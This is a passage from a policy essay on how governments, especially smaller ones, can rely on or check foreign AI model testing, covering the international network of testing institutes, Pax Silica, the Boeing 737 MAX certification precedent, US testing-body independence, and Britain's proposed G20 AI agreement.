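A government that receives a partner's test results can still ignore them. If it relies on them instead of running its own tests, it repeats any mistakes the partner made.

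### The network of institutes

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", and the network now concentrates on the science of testing.

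Members have run three joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third and largest covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that members tested two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely in about 57% of tests and the other in about 35%.

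Members also used AI models to grade the agents' behaviour in the exercise, and the models disagreed with human graders 23% to 28% of the time. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the humans. A small team testing in its own language should therefore have people check a sample of the grades.

The members used public tests, hid the models' names and studied their own methods more than the results, so ministers could not have used the exercise to decide whether to buy a particular product. The United States was not among the listed participants.

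In July 2026 the members presented their first guide to good practice at a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes advice from individual members. France's institute recommends that teams with little money first ask what decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests. Canada's institute advises testers to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold details that would help someone misuse a model.

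The network has made it easier to compare results, but its published work doesn't commit members to share confidential findings about unreleased models with each other. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, still listed what testers should share as an open question.

### The Australia–UK memorandum

Two governments can cooperate more closely than a network of ten. In May 2026 Australia and Britain signed a memorandum under which their institutes aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research, and support the network, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia probably has more to gain, since its institute was still being set up and Britain's AISI had already tested models that Australians had not seen.

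The department's overview mentions neither early access to models nor findings that a company gave in confidence. If AISI has promised Anthropic to keep a result secret, a memorandum with Australia does not release it from that promise. Australia could ask AISI to negotiate permission to share results each time AISI agrees to test a new model.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

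The *Pax Silica Declaration* includes frontier models among the technologies on which members should cooperate, and says they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It doesn't mention testing models or giving notice before a cut-off. The promise of access gave little protection in practice. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had all signed the declaration six months before the US export order of June 2026, but the order exempted none of them.

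The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force. The European Commission announced the signing on 25 June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The same day, a State Department representative said of the order that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

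At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The US government could cite it against a signatory that later passed an AI law.

Pax Silica has so far produced "few tangible outcomes" beyond the AI statement, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. They include a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot scheme to speed shipments through Panama. Bean still considers it the best-placed group for advancing American technological leadership. That is a different aim from protecting host countries, and a group led by the home government can't bargain against that government. But its meetings are a good place for members to ask Washington for 30 days'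 notice before a cut-off.

China is building its own group. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

### How Europe relied on American aircraft tests

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's tests for decades. The country that makes an aircraft takes the lead in certifying it, and other countries then approve it, according to BloombergQuint's *FAA Faces Stunning Rebuff as World Races Ahead to Ground 737 Max*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore certified the Boeing 737 MAX first. After a 2011 agreement with the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) became less and less involved in projects that the FAA approved.

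A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Fortune (2019) reported that China, Australia and Singapore grounded the aircraft while the FAA still called it safe. Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) reports that the FAA had seen "no basis" for a grounding but changed its mind, citing new evidence from the crash site. The United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

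A US congressional committee later found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which had let Boeing certify some of its own safety checks, Travel Weekly reported. The committee called this regulatory capture. European regulators had relied on the FAA, so they had also relied partly on Boeing.

EASA then made its own assessment, which took about 20 experts around 20 months. Its executive director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had "started from scratch" and re-examined the original safety analysis (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA also ran its own flight and simulator tests, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The agency cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

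Europe kept working with the FAA, but Ky said EASA had ended the trend towards less involvement and would review American projects more closely.

### What this means for AI tests

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days, before they knew exactly what was wrong with it. EASA then took almost two years to decide that it was safe to fly again. A small country can likewise keep the power to suspend a model even if it can't afford to test it thoroughly. It should not have to wait for the developer's home government to agree there is a problem.

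Before relying on foreign AI tests, officials should ask which parts the company ran itself, whether the tester examined the version now on sale, and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result. They should also repeat a few of the tests.

Suppose a foreign institute reports that a model passed 40 tests, but ten of those results are wrong. A team that repeats four tests chosen at random has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and a team that repeats eight has about a 92% chance. This assumes that the team would recognise a wrong result and that it can use the same model, which most countries can't do until the model is on sale.

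Relying on foreign tests is riskier for AI than for aircraft. International law makes the country that builds an aircraft responsible for certifying it, but no such rule obliges the United States to test AI models for other countries. Aircraft designs also change slowly, while a company can update a model every few weeks. And everyone can see a plane crash, but a model that helps criminals break into a bank may leave no sign that it was involved.

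### The independence of the American testing body

The American counterpart to AISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. The AP also reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

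A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office made the September request that kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. If the report is right, an official who helps decide when foreigners may see a model would also supervise some of the people who judge how dangerous it is.

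Critics told the Associated Press they feared that CAISSI might change or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a result, but foreign governments can't check this while CAISSI publishes nothing. For them, whether CAISSI publishes matters more than whom it reports to, because other institutes could repeat its tests if it published its methods and results.

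Other American agencies may learn more about new models than CAISI does. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release, and put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what the government should evaluate in that time. The agencies may therefore use it to protect American networks.

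A foreign government should therefore treat an American assurance as one piece of evidence. An American warning would normally deserve more weight, because the administration wants to sell American AI abroad. But the disputed order against Fable 5 shows that warnings can be politically motivated too.

### The case for coordination

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued on 3 June that middle powers could respond to models such as Mythos in two ways. They could align with the United States or China and offer data, energy or other favours in return for access, or they could coordinate with each other. It preferred coordination because alignment "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis". Nine days later, the US order cut off allies as well as everyone else.

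Its argument draws on the cyberattacks of 2017, when a malicious program spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England until a young researcher found a way to stop it. Chatham House concludes that countries need trusted technical experts, reliable information and private channels of communication in a crisis. It makes three main proposals:

- the network of institutes should share information about threats and support rapid-response teams that can work across borders
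- governments and companies should form groups to exchange warnings, and countries should negotiate with AI companies as a bloc
- Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private talks in an emergency

Sharing warnings is the easiest of these to start, because a government doesn't need an AI company's permission to describe an attack on its own computers. In late November 2026, a cyberattack knocked services offline at Britain's work and pensions ministry, and the prime minister said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Other pensions ministries would benefit from learning quickly how the attackers got in.

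The network of institutes may be the wrong body for this job. Chatham House acknowledges that the network was not designed for political action, and its members are mostly experts in testing, not in restoring a hospital's computers. National cyber agencies already issue joint guidance and would be a better place to start.

In a modest example of countries dealing with a company together, Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. One briefing could inform regulators in many countries, including some that Anthropic would never have briefed individually.

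### Obstacles to acting together

**Differing interests.** In consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, only governments put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A coalition that demands early testing could therefore lose members to a company that offers them training and free credits. The United States belongs to the network of institutes, so host countries would need a separate group to negotiate over American restrictions.

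**Secrecy.** A company that lets one institute test an unreleased model may reasonably worry about leaks if nine others can read the results. If each of the ten institutes had a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%.

Institutes can reduce the risk by sharing less detail with more people. All the partners might learn that a model can break into a certain kind of network, while only two or three see how it did so. AISI and Anthropic used a similar arrangement for the transcripts of the July incident. The testing agreement should allow this from the beginning, for example:

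> The institute may share its conclusions with the partner institutes listed in the annex. It may share technical details with those that meet the same security standard.

**Separate deals.** Suppose five countries jointly ask a company for early access on terms worth 10 to each country, and every deal costs the company what it is worth to the country. A joint agreement would cost the company 50. The company instead offers one country a deal worth 12 if it leaves the group. The other four then have less bargaining power and settle for 4 each, so the company pays 12 + (4 × 4) = 28 and saves 22.

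The country that leaves gains 2. Every other member has the same incentive to leave, and reason to fear being left with 4 if another country leaves first.

A clause giving all five members any better terms that one of them receives would remove the company's incentive to favour one member after signing. If the company offered 12 to one country, it would have to offer 12 to all five, a total of 60. But the clause has no effect until the company agrees to it, so during the talks the members could promise to show each other every offer and to sign on the same day.

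The clause could also discourage a company from helping one country with a local problem, such as a model's poor safety in the country's language. So it should cover only a few terms, such as how soon testers get access to a model and how much notice they receive before losing it.

Even close allies are tempted to act alone, as Britain was when it asked Washington for its own exemption from the June export order.

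### Britain's plan for the G20

In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the position to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee what the agreement should contain. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact":

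1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham cited a letter in which AISI warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it but said it was "highly uncertain" about this. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

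The principle on independent checks would help host countries most, but it leaves open whether a company must let the experts in, who chooses and pays them, and whether they may publish what they find. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may settle some of these questions.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could be valuable to a government that has three testers, but AISI's early access depends on the companies and the US government. A country that accepts the offer should ask what AISI could still provide if it lost that access again.

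Companies and other governments have said little in public about the four principles. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before he announced the principles, but his office's account does not report their answers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the plan.

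The American position before the announcement was not encouraging. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

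One advantage of the G20 over a coalition of host countries is that it includes both of the main home governments. But it works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the agreement. Prompt incident reporting may be the easiest principle to turn into a commitment, because Washington and Beijing each want to hear about dangerous failures in the other's models.

Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would be simpler for companies and would make it harder for them to play countries off against each other. But the G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. A host country could pass a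 short law on incident reports now and adjust its form later if the G20 agrees on a common one.
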